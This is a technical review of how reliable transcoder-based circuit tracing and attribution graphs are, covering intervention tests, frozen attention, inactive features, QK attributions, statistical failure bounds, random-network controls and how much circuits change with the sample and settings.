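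The 0.72 reflects only the order of the effects, so it doesn't show that the graph predicts their size. It also ignores their direction, because influence has no sign and the researchers took the absolute value of each change. If the graph showed one feature promoting another that it actually suppressed, the result would still count as a success.

The third experiment tested the local replacement model as a whole. The researchers perturbed it and the original model in the same way at a single token position, with attention patterns frozen in both, and compared the resulting changes layer by layer. They tried pushing in random directions, pushing along the direction a feature reads, and changing an earlier feature, which they consider the most realistic of the three. One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised error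 of about 0.4. A predicted change with the same length as the real one and a cosine similarity of 0.8 would have a normalised error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so on average the figures fit a prediction of about the right size that points about 37 degrees away from the real change.

The match became much worse over later layers. The direction of the change drifted gradually, but its size could be very inaccurate. The researchers suspect the cause is that the local replacement model freezes normalisation, whereas the original model rescales its activity after a perturbation. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. Using a larger transcoder to reduce reconstruction error may therefore make the replacement model respond less like the original. PLTs had similar cosine similarities. Their error was lower one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest PLTs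 it grew slightly faster over the following layers.

These results suggest that a graph can predict the effects of an intervention reasonably well a few layers later, but poorly many layers later. This seriously limits claims about reliability, which have to connect something in the prompt to the output. The case studies probably had better results because their questions were easier, such as whether a group's total activity went up or down.

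### Why a passed test may prove little

Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word. Suppressing A in the original model with attention patterns fixed nearly repeats the calculation that produced the edge from A to B, so B is almost certain to fall. The fall is guaranteed if the patching range ends at the layer where B reads. Ameisen and colleagues say the real test is therefore whether C and the output change as predicted.

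The 0.72 figure combines all pairs, and the ablations covered three layers, so some of the agreement probably comes from nearby pairs with strong direct edges. A separate figure for pairs connected only through other features would be more informative.

Researchers must also often push features to values that never occur naturally. Ablating a group of features often changes the output very little, so Ameisen and colleagues set features to negative multiples of their normal activity. When they insert a feature that was inactive on the prompt, they often make it much stronger than normal. They suspect their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, even when the features have the right role.

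A rough calculation shows what a large factor may mean. Suppose a group carries a fraction s of a signal that a later step reads, and the effect is linear. Multiplying the group's activity by −m leaves

1 − s − s × m

of the signal, which is zero when s = 1/(1 + m). If a factor of −1 is needed to cancel the signal, the group carries half of it. If −5 is needed, as with the strength at which the "middle A" feature in the acronym example finally had an effect, it carries about a sixth. The claim "the model uses this feature" might then be true while most of the mechanism lies elsewhere. Very negative values may also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the feature's normal role.

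Choosing the range of layers is another source of false confidence. Ameisen and colleagues typically reported the range with the largest effect, as in the acronym tests. If an irrelevant feature had a 5% chance of appearing to work at any one layer, its chance of appearing to work at least once across 17 independent layers would be 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or 58%. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real figure would be lower, but choosing the best of many tries always favours the hypothesis. A researcher could avoid this bias by choosing the range on some prompts and reporting results on others.

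A failed test can also mislead. Chen and colleagues found that replacing a single CLT feature's activity often had no effect on the task because other features carried the same information or compensated for the loss. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect, although thousands were active. When features were ranked by this test, keeping more of them stopped helping almost immediately. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, increasing the number of features kept in Llama from 50 to 200 reduced the divergence from the original model only from 1.26 to 1.22. When features were ranked with a single backward pass, the same increase reduced it from 1.33 to 0.85.

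In one example, a feature for tokens that begin with J and another for the name "Jacob" together contributed less than the sum of their separate contributions, which suggests that their information overlaps. Removing either one could leave the model's answer unchanged even though the answer depends on what they share. An unchanged answer after removing one feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature doesn't matter, and researchers should also remove groups of features that could substitute for one another. Finding such groups by brute force isn't feasible, since 4,000 active features form about 8 million pairs.

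### Mechanisms with a known answer

When researchers know a model's mechanism, they can compare a trace with it directly. Olah built one of the simplest cases, a model that takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It computes each output with two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

where ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these features. Olah then made one input p, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that recognised p and wrote the whole answer for it at once. It also rotated the three ordinary features so that they stayed silent on p. The original model has no special treatment of p.

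The sparsity penalty explains why, because handling p faithfully takes three active features and the memorised version takes only one. Olah found that memorisation depended on how often p was repeated multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty.

Perturbing the input can show that a transcoder feature computes something different from the model. Suppose the memorising feature has activity x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 and writes this number to the first three outputs. On p, it correctly writes 1, 1, 1, so reconstruction error is zero. If x₁ rises to 1.1, the original model returns 1.1, 1, 1, but the feature writes 1.1, 1.1, 1.1. Real training text contains many repeated passages, and real models probably memorise some of them, so a memorisation feature in a graph could come from either the model or the transcoder. Olah describes the work as very preliminary, and a toy example like this can't show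 how often transcoders invent such features in real models.

CLTs can also go wrong because their features can skip steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* trained CLTs on a small model that computes a logical function in a known series of steps. The CLT could replace these steps with a sum of one-step links that gave the same results. For example, a model might check in its first layer whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, then check in its second layer whether both are true. Only 4 of the 16 possible inputs make the answer true. A CLT can give each of these four inputs its own feature at the first layer, and those features can write the final answer directly to the second. The graph would then show a lookup table instead of a two-step calculation, even though the reconstruction is perfect.

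The study found that common sparsity penalties, which favour one feature that writes to many layers over separate features at each layer, can encourage this shortcut. It also reports preliminary evidence that CLTs and PLTs sometimes suggest sharply different mechanisms for the same behaviour in real language models.

The Copenhagen and Denmark features, which reinforce each other in the PLT graph but not in the CLT graph, may be a case of this. Ameisen and colleagues did not establish whether they reinforce each other in the original model. One could test this by suppressing the Denmark signal in a middle layer of that model and checking whether the later Copenhagen signal weakens.

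Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* studied how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Michael Hanna and colleagues had already found MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features, traced this prompt, and measured how strongly each influential feature promoted or suppressed every possible final year, for about 100 starting years.

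The CLT found features that favour later years, but the feature with the strongest influence on the answer "18" favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another feature affected the output only when the starting year was 11, more like an entry in a lookup table than a general comparison. Another influential feature in the graph favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task needs. The graph also included a feature that promoted even numbers after odd ones and also fired before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

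Goodfire's result partly supports the method, since the trace found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the earlier work. It doesn't show whether the CLT found the same mechanism, because Goodfire selected the features from one prompt and measured each one's direct contribution in isolation, without interventions. Several narrow features might together behave like the known neurons, or the CLT might have replaced a general comparison with many special cases. Suppressing the features found for 1711 and testing the model on other starting years would help distinguish these possibilities.

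### Training for faithfulness

Olah's toy suggests a way to train transcoders that respond as the original does. The Jacobian of an MLP block is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. On p, the true block changes only the first output when the first input moves, whereas the memorising feature changes all three. Jacobian matching adds a penalty for the difference between the two tables. Calculating the full tables would be very expensive, so the training program pushes both in random directions v and compares the responses:

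penalty = K × average over v of ‖J(MLP) v − J(transcoder) v‖²

where K is a constant. In the toy, this removed the memorising feature, though the features for the first three numbers remained slightly rotated.

Training a transcoder to match the model's Jacobian may not work as well on real models. The transcoder can improve the match artificially by learning features with large weights that are barely active, which change its Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. A perfect match may not be desirable either. If the model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, its true Jacobian contains one large effect for the concept and nine small ones that are side effects of superposition. Copying all ten would make the transcoder harder to interpret.

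In a related approach, Hu and colleagues trained transcoders on a real reasoning model with an extra training term that passes activity from one model into the other. With this term, their transcoders beat the baselines on all their internal measures. The term makes the two models' activity more interchangeable at the points where it passes between them, but this doesn't show that the features inside a layer correspond to the model's own steps.

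Shabalin and Piotrowski trained corrections to replacement models built from the model's own neurons. The loss combined each layer's reconstruction error with the divergence between the final outputs of the replacement and the original. Existing transcoders had a reconstruction error between those of two neuron versions, but their output divergence was much higher than that of any neuron version. This is partly expected, because the neuron versions were trained to reduce output divergence. They argue that a good replacement should also respond to perturbations as the original does, which low output divergence alone does not establish.

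Ameisen and colleagues are hopeful about optimising directly for mechanistic faithfulness but have not published results from doing so. Any such training also means that its objective can no longer serve as an independent test. For example, a transcoder trained to match the model's responses to small random perturbations will do well on them, so it needs a different check, such as making large changes to whole supernodes and measuring the effects many layers later.

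### What a sound validation reports

A published intervention test should give readers enough detail to judge how easily it could have failed. It should state:

- the predictions made before the test, including which features and output tokens should change, in which direction, and which should stay the same
- that the effects come from the original model, and whether attention patterns stayed frozen. Repeating the test with free attention shows whether the result holds as the model actually runs
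- the patching method, the range of layers and the strength of the change, with results for every range and strength tried and for plain ablation
- the results for indirect effects separately from those for direct edges, along with how many layers separate the cause from the effect
- a control, such as the same change applied to randomly chosen active features at the same layers and of similar strength
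- how many interventions the researchers tried and how many failed, including those on single features and on groups that might compensate for one another
- how much of the influence on the tested path comes from error nodes
- whether a second set of units, such as a PLT or the model's own neurons, gives the same intermediate steps
- how many prompts the test covered and how the researchers chose them, since results can vary widely between prompts

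## Finding the behaviour that a trace leaves out

Intervention tests can check the steps that a graph shows, but the step that determined the output may not be in the graph. Two design choices cause this, and a more accurate transcoder would not fix either. The software treats attention patterns as fixed, so the graph cannot show why information came from one part of the prompt rather than another. The software also includes only active features, so the graph cannot show that an output depended on a feature being inactive.

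### Frozen attention

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) splits an attention head's work into a query-key (QK) part, which sets where the head copies from, and an output-value (OV) part, which sets what it copies. An attribution graph covers only the OV part.

Ameisen and colleagues show what an attribution graph can leave out with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". In the graph, "Sally" features on the earlier token have direct edges to the output and to features that promote "Sally". These edges show that the model wrote "Sally" because the name was in the prompt. They don't explain why the attention heads copied the name rather than another word from the prompt, such as "visiting" or "sad".

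Elhage and colleagues had already worked out how models with only two layers and no MLP blocks complete a repeated phrase such as "Aunt Sally". One attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Sally" records that "Aunt" came before it. At the second "Aunt", an induction head gives that position a high weight and copies "Sally" from it. Ameisen and colleagues admit that their own graph is a step backwards in explaining this mechanism.

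The loss matters more when nobody knows the mechanism in advance. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph for the answer "B" mainly shows a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" leading to the output. It leaves out the important step of how the model identified 1945 as the answer. If 1945 had been option C, the graph would presumably have looked the same with C in place of B. Further manual work found three features that fire on the correct option, and interventions showed that they play a crucial role.

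Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention was not central, and they report many other cases where frozen attention made their graphs "essentially useless". Most later work, including *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, still freezes attention patterns, and the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes the same limitation. Yang and colleagues also freeze the patterns when they trace a model that reads images. They add maps of the image regions that the vision encoder attends to, which help a reader label features but don't explain why the model attended there.

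### Features that are switched off

Haiku has "can't answer" features that make it more likely to decline a question. Features for familiar names and for questions the model can answer suppress them. To explain why the model invented an answer, a researcher has to find out what kept the "can't answer" features off.

Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +5 from the form of the question and −7 from a feature for a familiar name. Its total input of −2 is below its threshold, so it is inactive and has no node in the graph. The graph therefore omits the most important event on this prompt, which is the familiar-name feature suppressing the "can't answer" feature. With an unfamiliar name, the −7 disappears, the total is +5 and the "can't answer" feature appears in the graph.

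The software could compute the edges into an inactive feature with one backward pass, as it does for an active one. But it is hard to know which inactive features to include, because Haiku's largest transcoder has over 100,000 of them for every active one.

Ameisen and colleagues narrowed the search with contrastive prompts. They paired prompts about a known name, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, "Michael Batkin", and looked at the features active in at least one prompt of each pair. These include the "can't answer" features, which fire for Batkin. A researcher can then add them to the Jordan graph and see what suppresses them. This works only for someone who already suspects that familiarity matters. A researcher who does not know what triggers a behaviour does not know which second prompt to write. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest ablating active features one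 at a time and listing the inactive features that switch on, which requires no such guess, but they have not reported results from this search.

Combining evidence from many prompts does not necessarily solve the problem. Researchers commonly discard meaningless connections by keeping only pairs of features that are often active together. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so this filter removes a connection that researchers would want to find.

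### Tracing why a head attended where it did

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended Anthropic's graphs to attention patterns. A head computes a score for each pair of positions, the query position that receives information and the key position that may supply it:

score = x(q)ᵀ W x(k)

Here x(q) and x(k) are the residual streams at the two positions, and W is a matrix built from the head's weights. A function called softmax then turns the scores for all key positions into attention weights that sum to 1. The method writes each residual stream as a sum of features, plus a constant and an error, and multiplies out:

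score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ(q) aⱼ(k) × vᵢᵀ W vⱼ + terms with constants and errors

where aᵢ(q) is the activity of feature i at the query position and vᵢ is its direction. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, and a reader looks at the largest. With 100 active features at each position, there are 102 × 102, or about 10,400, terms for one head and one pair of positions.

The researcher also needs to know which heads to examine. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate head loadings, the share of each edge that each head carried. With transcoder features this is impractical. Between two features ten layers apart in a model with 12 heads per layer, information has 13 options at every layer (any head, or staying in the residual stream), which gives 13¹⁰ routes, or about 140 billion. The backward pass adds up these routes without separating them. Kamath and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders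 on the residual stream at every layer instead, so that each edge spans a single layer. The loading of one head is then a simple product:

loading = a(s) × a(t) × v(t)ᵀ M v(s) × attention weight

where s and t are the source and target features and M is the matrix for what the head copies.

This design loses the linear edges through MLP blocks that made transcoders attractive, so an edge may hold only for the prompt being traced. The paths are also longer, with a step for every layer. Kamath and colleagues tried two alternatives that avoid sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, but errors accumulated over the layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. One was the multi-token transcoder, which, according to an update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, gives each feature its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. Kamath and colleagues publish no compute figures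 for any of the versions.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads scored the "Sally" position highly because they favoured names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side of the heads that carried most of the edge, roughly 3–10% of all heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. The intervention required this many heads because later heads compensated when others stopped attending. With the attention patterns of all other heads frozen, fewer than half as many were enough.

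On the multiple-choice question, the heads attended more to positions with "correct answer" features, especially when the context called for a choice between options. Kamath and colleagues weakened these features on option B and inserted them on A or C, which changed the answer. They traced the "correct answer" features back to features for 1945 as the end of the war and for the question itself, but error nodes hid the rest. The extended graph therefore shows how the model got from its judgement about 1945 to the letter B, but only part of how it reached that judgement.

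When asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku answered "Yes", and with "red" in place of "yellow" it answered "No". The researchers expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence of this. In both cases the features behind the answer got strong input from rather generic features on the word "banana", which did not clearly explain the opposite results. The difference was in which attention heads carried the input. One set attended to "banana" when the colour fitted and another set when it did not. Inserting "red" and suppressing "yellow" on the query side of these heads was enough to turn "Yes" into "No". A graph with frozen attention would have shown similar edges in both cases, with no sign that the deciding comparison took place inside the heads.

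The same heads seem to check sums. For "18+5=23?" they matched the "5" with a feature for numbers that are five apart, and the researchers again found no clear sign that the model had first calculated 23. An explanation based on how Haiku generally adds would probably have described the wrong mechanism.

The method explains attention scores, but a position's attention weight also depends on the scores of competing positions. If two positions both score 4, each gets half the attention. If the second drops to 1, the first rises to 95%, although none of its own terms have changed. Kamath and colleagues can see the terms for every position but have no automatic way to find the ones that mattered because they kept attention away from a position. They also left the effect of word order on the "Aunt Sally" heads for later work. They label heads by their role on one prompt but don't expect that to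 be the heads' only role. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for studying attention heads, modelled on displays of how a feature behaves over the whole data distribution.

### Replacing the attention blocks

Another approach is to replace attention with sparse parts too, as transcoders do for MLP blocks. nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, a pseudonymous LessWrong post from November 2026, does this for GPT-2 with three types of transcoder, one each for the QK part, the value part (what a head copies) and the MLP blocks. The QK type consists of two transcoders per layer, one for queries and one for keys. Each reads the residual stream and rebuilds the vectors that every head in the layer uses to compute its scores:

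rebuilt score = q̂ · k̂ ÷ 8

where q̂ and k̂ are the rebuilt query and key, and 8 is GPT-2's scaling constant (the square root of the vectors' length, 64).

About 10 to 20 features are active per token in these transcoders, with more in later layers than in early ones. A score then breaks down into roughly 100 to 400 pairs of features, far fewer than the 10,400 in the example above, probably in part because these features only have to represent what the heads read. This requires at least four trained dictionaries per layer instead of one. Errors can also spread in a new way, because a badly rebuilt pattern makes a head copy from the wrong place. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and a model that handles long documents may need more features.

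Two other efforts use low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, which breaks an attention block into many small heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer model and recovered a clear graph of induction. The researchers found nothing more interesting and attributed this to the model's limited abilities. The OpenMOSS group has since applied the idea to Qwen3-1.7B, and anyone can generate the resulting graphs on Neuronpedia, where Lorsa units appear as a separate kind of node. Both models are much smaller than the ones companies deploy.

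### How to recognise a missing step

A graph can have a high completeness score and pass its intervention tests without containing the step that decided the output. A simple test, illustrated by the multiple-choice graph, is whether someone could have drawn the same graph for a wrong answer. If so, the graph doesn't explain why the model chose the right one.

1. Before opening the graph, write the question as a choice between the actual output and a specific alternative: "why B and not C?", or "why an answer and not a refusal?"
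2. Find a second prompt, as close to the first as possible, on which the model gives the alternative. Moving 1945 to option C or replacing "yellow" with "red" are examples. Trace both prompts.
3. Compare the features that feed the output in the two graphs. If they differ, follow the difference back to the prompt. If they are nearly the same, or if the only difference is which token the model copied, suspect attention.
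4. Compare the recorded attention patterns, which needs no extra training. As a direct test, run the second prompt with the patterns from the first, provided that the two prompts line up token by token. If the output switches to the first prompt's answer, the deciding step affects the patterns, and the next thing to look at is the QK terms of the heads that changed.
5. List the features that are active on only one of the two prompts. Add the missing ones to each graph as inactive nodes and look for large negative edges into them.
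6. Repeat the main interventions with attention patterns free. A much larger or smaller effect than with frozen patterns means that features act through attention, or that other heads compensate.
7. Check the error nodes on the tokens that differ between the prompts, since a step can also be missing because the transcoder has no feature for it.

The procedure depends on a second prompt that flips the output with only a small change to the first. If nobody can find one, steps 2 to 5 can't be carried out, and a graph that looks complete deserves less trust than usual.

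### How often tracing gives a useful account

In the best-known estimate of how often the method works, Lindsey and colleagues say it gives "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of prompts. They built the method, picked the prompts and judged the results themselves, and satisfying insight is a weaker standard than a complete explanation.

The published estimate of a quarter therefore doesn't predict a team's success rate on its own traffic. To estimate that rate, the team would have to draw prompts at random, decide beforehand what counts as an explanation, and report every result. If 25 of 100 prompts succeeded, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 17% to 35%. The published estimate dates from March 2025, before the work on QK attributions. Kamath and colleagues call that work a significant qualitative improvement but don't give an updated estimate.

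Prompts where the behaviour depends mainly on attention are probably common among the remaining three quarters of prompts, so explanations will be missing more often for some kinds of behaviour than for others. A team that reads only its successful traces would get a skewed picture of how its model works.

### Long reasoning and agent sessions

Both gaps probably matter more in long sessions. Over 4,000 tokens of reasoning, attention repeatedly determines which earlier steps the model relies on. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* builds a separate graph for each reasoning step and looks for structural patterns that distinguish sound steps from faulty ones. This can flag a suspicious step without anyone understanding it. However, if the attention patterns are frozen, a graph of one step can show that the model used an earlier result, but not why it used that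 result and ignored a correction two paragraphs later.

If each step had a one-in-four chance of being explained and the steps were independent, the chance of explaining two in a row would be about 6%, so the figure for single prompts doesn't directly apply to a whole session.

An agent that picks a tool from a list in its instructions is much like the model answering the multiple-choice question. The memory updates in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* are an example. If the model chose to delete a stored fact, a graph could show an edge from "DELETE" in the instructions to "DELETE" in the output but leave out what made deletion the right or wrong choice.

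QK attributions could help here, but the number of terms grows quickly. Explaining why one head at the last token of a 10,000-token session attended to one position rather than the others would mean considering 10,000 key positions with about 10,400 terms each, or roughly 100 million terms. Most are tiny, and a program can sort them, but it can't yet identify which negative terms determined where the head attended.

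Many questions about agents also concern something that did not happen, such as why an agent deleted a file without asking for confirmation. If the model has features for asking and something suppressed them, the default graph omits them. To identify them, an auditor would need a nearly identical session in which the agent did ask, and finding one may take many reruns if the session is long and includes many tool results.

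## Moving from traces of single prompts to a claim about many

The "DAG" trace and its suppression tests support a claim about one output. They don't show that the 18-layer research model completes other acronyms this way. The model may have memorised common acronyms, and it may use another method when an acronym skips a word or takes two letters from the same word.

People tend to state explanations in general terms, which hides the gap between the prompts traced and the prompts the claim covers. For example, "Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the last digit of a sum and its rough size separately" sounds as if it applies to all of Haiku's addition. But when Kamath and colleagues traced how Haiku judges whether 18 + 5 is 23, they found no clear sign that it had first calculated the sum.

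A researcher can try to extend an explanation of one prompt to many by sampling prompts and counting how often the explanation holds, but the resulting rate applies only to the kind of prompt sampled. The researcher can also read the transcoder's weights, which are the same for every prompt, but most of them are very hard to interpret.

### Counting failures in a sample

Suppose the claim is that Gemma-2-2B, when asked for the capital of the state that contains a given city, works out the state first. To test it, a team would:

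1. Define the population: which cities, which wordings, and how often each occurs.
2. Decide what counts as a failure before tracing anything. A failure might be a graph with no features for the state, or an answer that stays the same when someone suppresses those features. A graph that nobody can read should count as a failure too.
3. Draw prompts from the population at random, each independently of the others.
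4. Trace and test every prompt drawn, and count the failures.

With k failures in n prompts, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is the p that solves

Σ C(n,i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts out of n. The left side is the chance of seeing k failures or fewer when the true rate is p. With no failures it reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives the bound of about 3/n used earlier.

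| Failures seen | Bound from 260 prompts | Prompts needed for a bound of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15% | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 1.8% | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 2.4% | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 4.0% | 10.5 million |

Ameisen and colleagues evaluated their graphs on only 260 prompts because of the expense. At a minute or two of GPU time per trace, three million traces would take 50,000 to 100,000 GPU hours, which a frontier developer could pay for. But nobody can read three million graphs, so software would have to decide which traces fail. If it misses half of the real failures, the true bound is twice the calculated one. If it wrongly reports a failure once in a thousand traces, people have to recheck about 3,000 false failures before the team can claim a failure rate below 0.1%.

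Published results can already support modest bounds of this kind. Patel and colleagues' annotation pipeline found a group of features for the unstated middle step in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. If those questions had been a random sample, the pipeline would fail to find the group for less than 7.6% of such questions, with 95% confidence. But the researchers wrote the questions themselves, so the bound would apply only to questions written the same way. It also covers only whether the pipeline found the group, which is a weaker test than suppressing the group on every prompt.

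The prompts must also be independent. If the 260 prompts came from 26 users who each sent ten near-copies of one request, the sample would contain only 26 separate pieces of evidence, and the bound would be about 11%.

### When the traffic changes

The bound applies to the population that the team sampled. How far it stretches depends on how much the traffic changes. Let P(x) be the share of the old traffic made up of prompt x, Q(x) its share of the new traffic, and fail(x) equal 1 if x leads to a failure and 0 otherwise. If no prompt becomes more than r times as common as before, then

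new failure rate = Σ Q(x) fail(x) ≤ r × Σ P(x) fail(x) = r × old failure rate

A bound of 1.15% therefore becomes 11.5% if some prompts become ten times as common. If users start sending prompts that never occurred before, r is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee.

An attacker can make r as large as they like by sending only prompts of a type on which the model always fails. If that type makes up one in a thousand prompts in ordinary traffic, a random sample of 260 prompts from that traffic has a 77% chance of containing none of them.

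Sampling each known type of prompt separately gives bounds on the failure rate that hold even if the mix of types changes, as long as the prompts within each type stay similar. To bound the failure rate at 1% for each of 20 types, a team needs about 300 prompts without a failure per type, or 6,000 in all. These bounds don't cover types of prompt that nobody thought of.

### Explanations found in networks that have learned nothing

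A method that finds an explanation whether or not there is one could pass on all 260 prompts, so a sample can't protect against this fault. In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparent responses in parts of the brain using the standard analyses of the time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from AI, in which probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery produced plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights.

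The remedy proposed there is to run the whole method on randomised copies of the network as well. If B copies are analysed, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) ÷ (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so even a small test can reach the usual 5% threshold.

The paper's experiments apply this test to probes, not circuits. For each layer of BERT, an older language model from Google, the researchers trained a probe to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes for all layers beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT, probably because much of the information is in the words themselves and survives random layers. In another test, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from their names, and those on the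 last layers of a trained model clearly beat those on randomised layers. The comparison can therefore separate what a model has learned from what its input already contained.

The same test is harder to run on attribution graphs. A randomised copy has different MLP outputs, so it needs its own transcoder, and training 20 of them would take about 20 times as much compute as training one.

According to *Dead Salmons*, the closest existing version of this practice for circuits is a set of hypothesis tests that Shi and colleagues published in 2024. These tests evaluate one circuit that someone has already found, but they don't show whether a researcher with different prompts or settings would have found the same one.

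### Several explanations that fit equally well

More data doesn't always identify the right explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows this with a model that has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Suppose a researcher tests a possible circuit by setting every node outside it to 0 and checking whether the output is still right.

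| Circuit kept | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither node | 0 | 0 (wrong) |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 |

Three circuits pass perfectly, and more samples of X won't distinguish them. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B. Statisticians call such a question non-identifiable because the evidence doesn't single out one answer.

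A different kind of test does separate them. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the model outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. As long as some candidate matches the model exactly on every test, adding a new type of test may shrink the set of explanations that fit but cannot enlarge it. In a large model, though, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate the candidates. Until someone finds them, the result to report is the whole set of explanations that fit.

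The same difficulty affects transcoder graphs, because several features can carry the same information and different sets of features can add up to the same MLP output. A sample of 260 prompts could therefore support two mechanisms equally well.

*Dead Salmons* accepts that the network may implement one particular algorithm and that better methods may find it, but points out that anyone who holds this view still needs evidence that rules out the alternatives.

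### How much circuits change with the sample and the settings

If a circuit describes how a model handles a whole class of prompts, it should stay roughly the same when researchers draw a new sample from that class. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They used edge attribution patching, an older and faster method that finds circuits without transcoders. For each connection, or edge, between the model's attention heads and MLP blocks, it estimates how much the output would change if the edge's signal came from a slightly altered prompt. It averages these estimates over a dataset and keeps the edges with the largest scores.

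An edge's importance varied a lot between prompts. With exact effects, calculated on GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's score was often about half its mean. With the fast estimates, it often exceeded the mean. The average over a dataset therefore depends heavily on which prompts are in it.

To measure the effect on whole circuits, they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They resampled the original dataset 100 times and found a circuit from each new dataset. The overlap averaged 0.56 across models and tasks, so two circuits of 20 edges would share about 14. It was higher, at about 0.8, when they generated new data of the same kind or paraphrased the prompts. They suggest 0.8 under resampling as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable, and the average in their study is below that. The circuits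 were also less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small.

Settings mattered even more. On the task of choosing a later year, two reasonable choices of settings for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges, with only three edges in common. The circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of the prompts, so a researcher could not decide which one to publish from accuracy alone.

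In 2024, Miller and colleagues showed that measures of a circuit's faithfulness are very sensitive to small choices in how a researcher removes the rest of the model. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven choices at once and turned each resulting circuit into a statement that a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Each statement reported which layers contributed most (early, middle or late) and whether the circuit was small, medium or large.

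Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work, on GPT-2 small and the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two combinations picked at random led to different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, from 41% of the combinations, was that a large circuit in the early layers performed the task. The next most common, from 28%, was that a small circuit in the late layers did.

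Part of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes, from 10 edges to 10,000. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and dropped size from the statement, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The method does better than random, but two competent analysts could still easily give contradictory accounts. These results come from a single-author preprint about one small model and one task, and the size of the disagreement also depends on how the circuits are turned into statements.

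Circuits with different edges might still do the same computation. Mahale cites a study by Bayat Makou and colleagues that found this when the input statistics changed but the task stayed the same. In Mahale's own data, the circuits' functions agreed hardly more often than chance. This disagreement is unresolved, and it matters for reliability because a claim about what a model computes could still hold if the edges changed, while a claim about particular components could not.

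*CircuitSteer* (2026) reports a case where drawing a new sample of prompts changed the circuits' edges more than their steering effect. It traced circuits of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B, using two separate random draws of example prompts. The circuits from the two draws shared 77% of their edges for toxic text and 58% for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The steering directions calculated from these circuits were much more alike, with cosine similarities of about 0.90 and 0.97, and they reduced each behaviour by similar amounts.

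Researchers can also design a method to be stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) bases each circuit on 1,000 random deletions, and pairs of circuits found with different random seeds had an average overlap of 0.973. But the test used image classifiers, and a stable method can still return the same wrong circuit every time.

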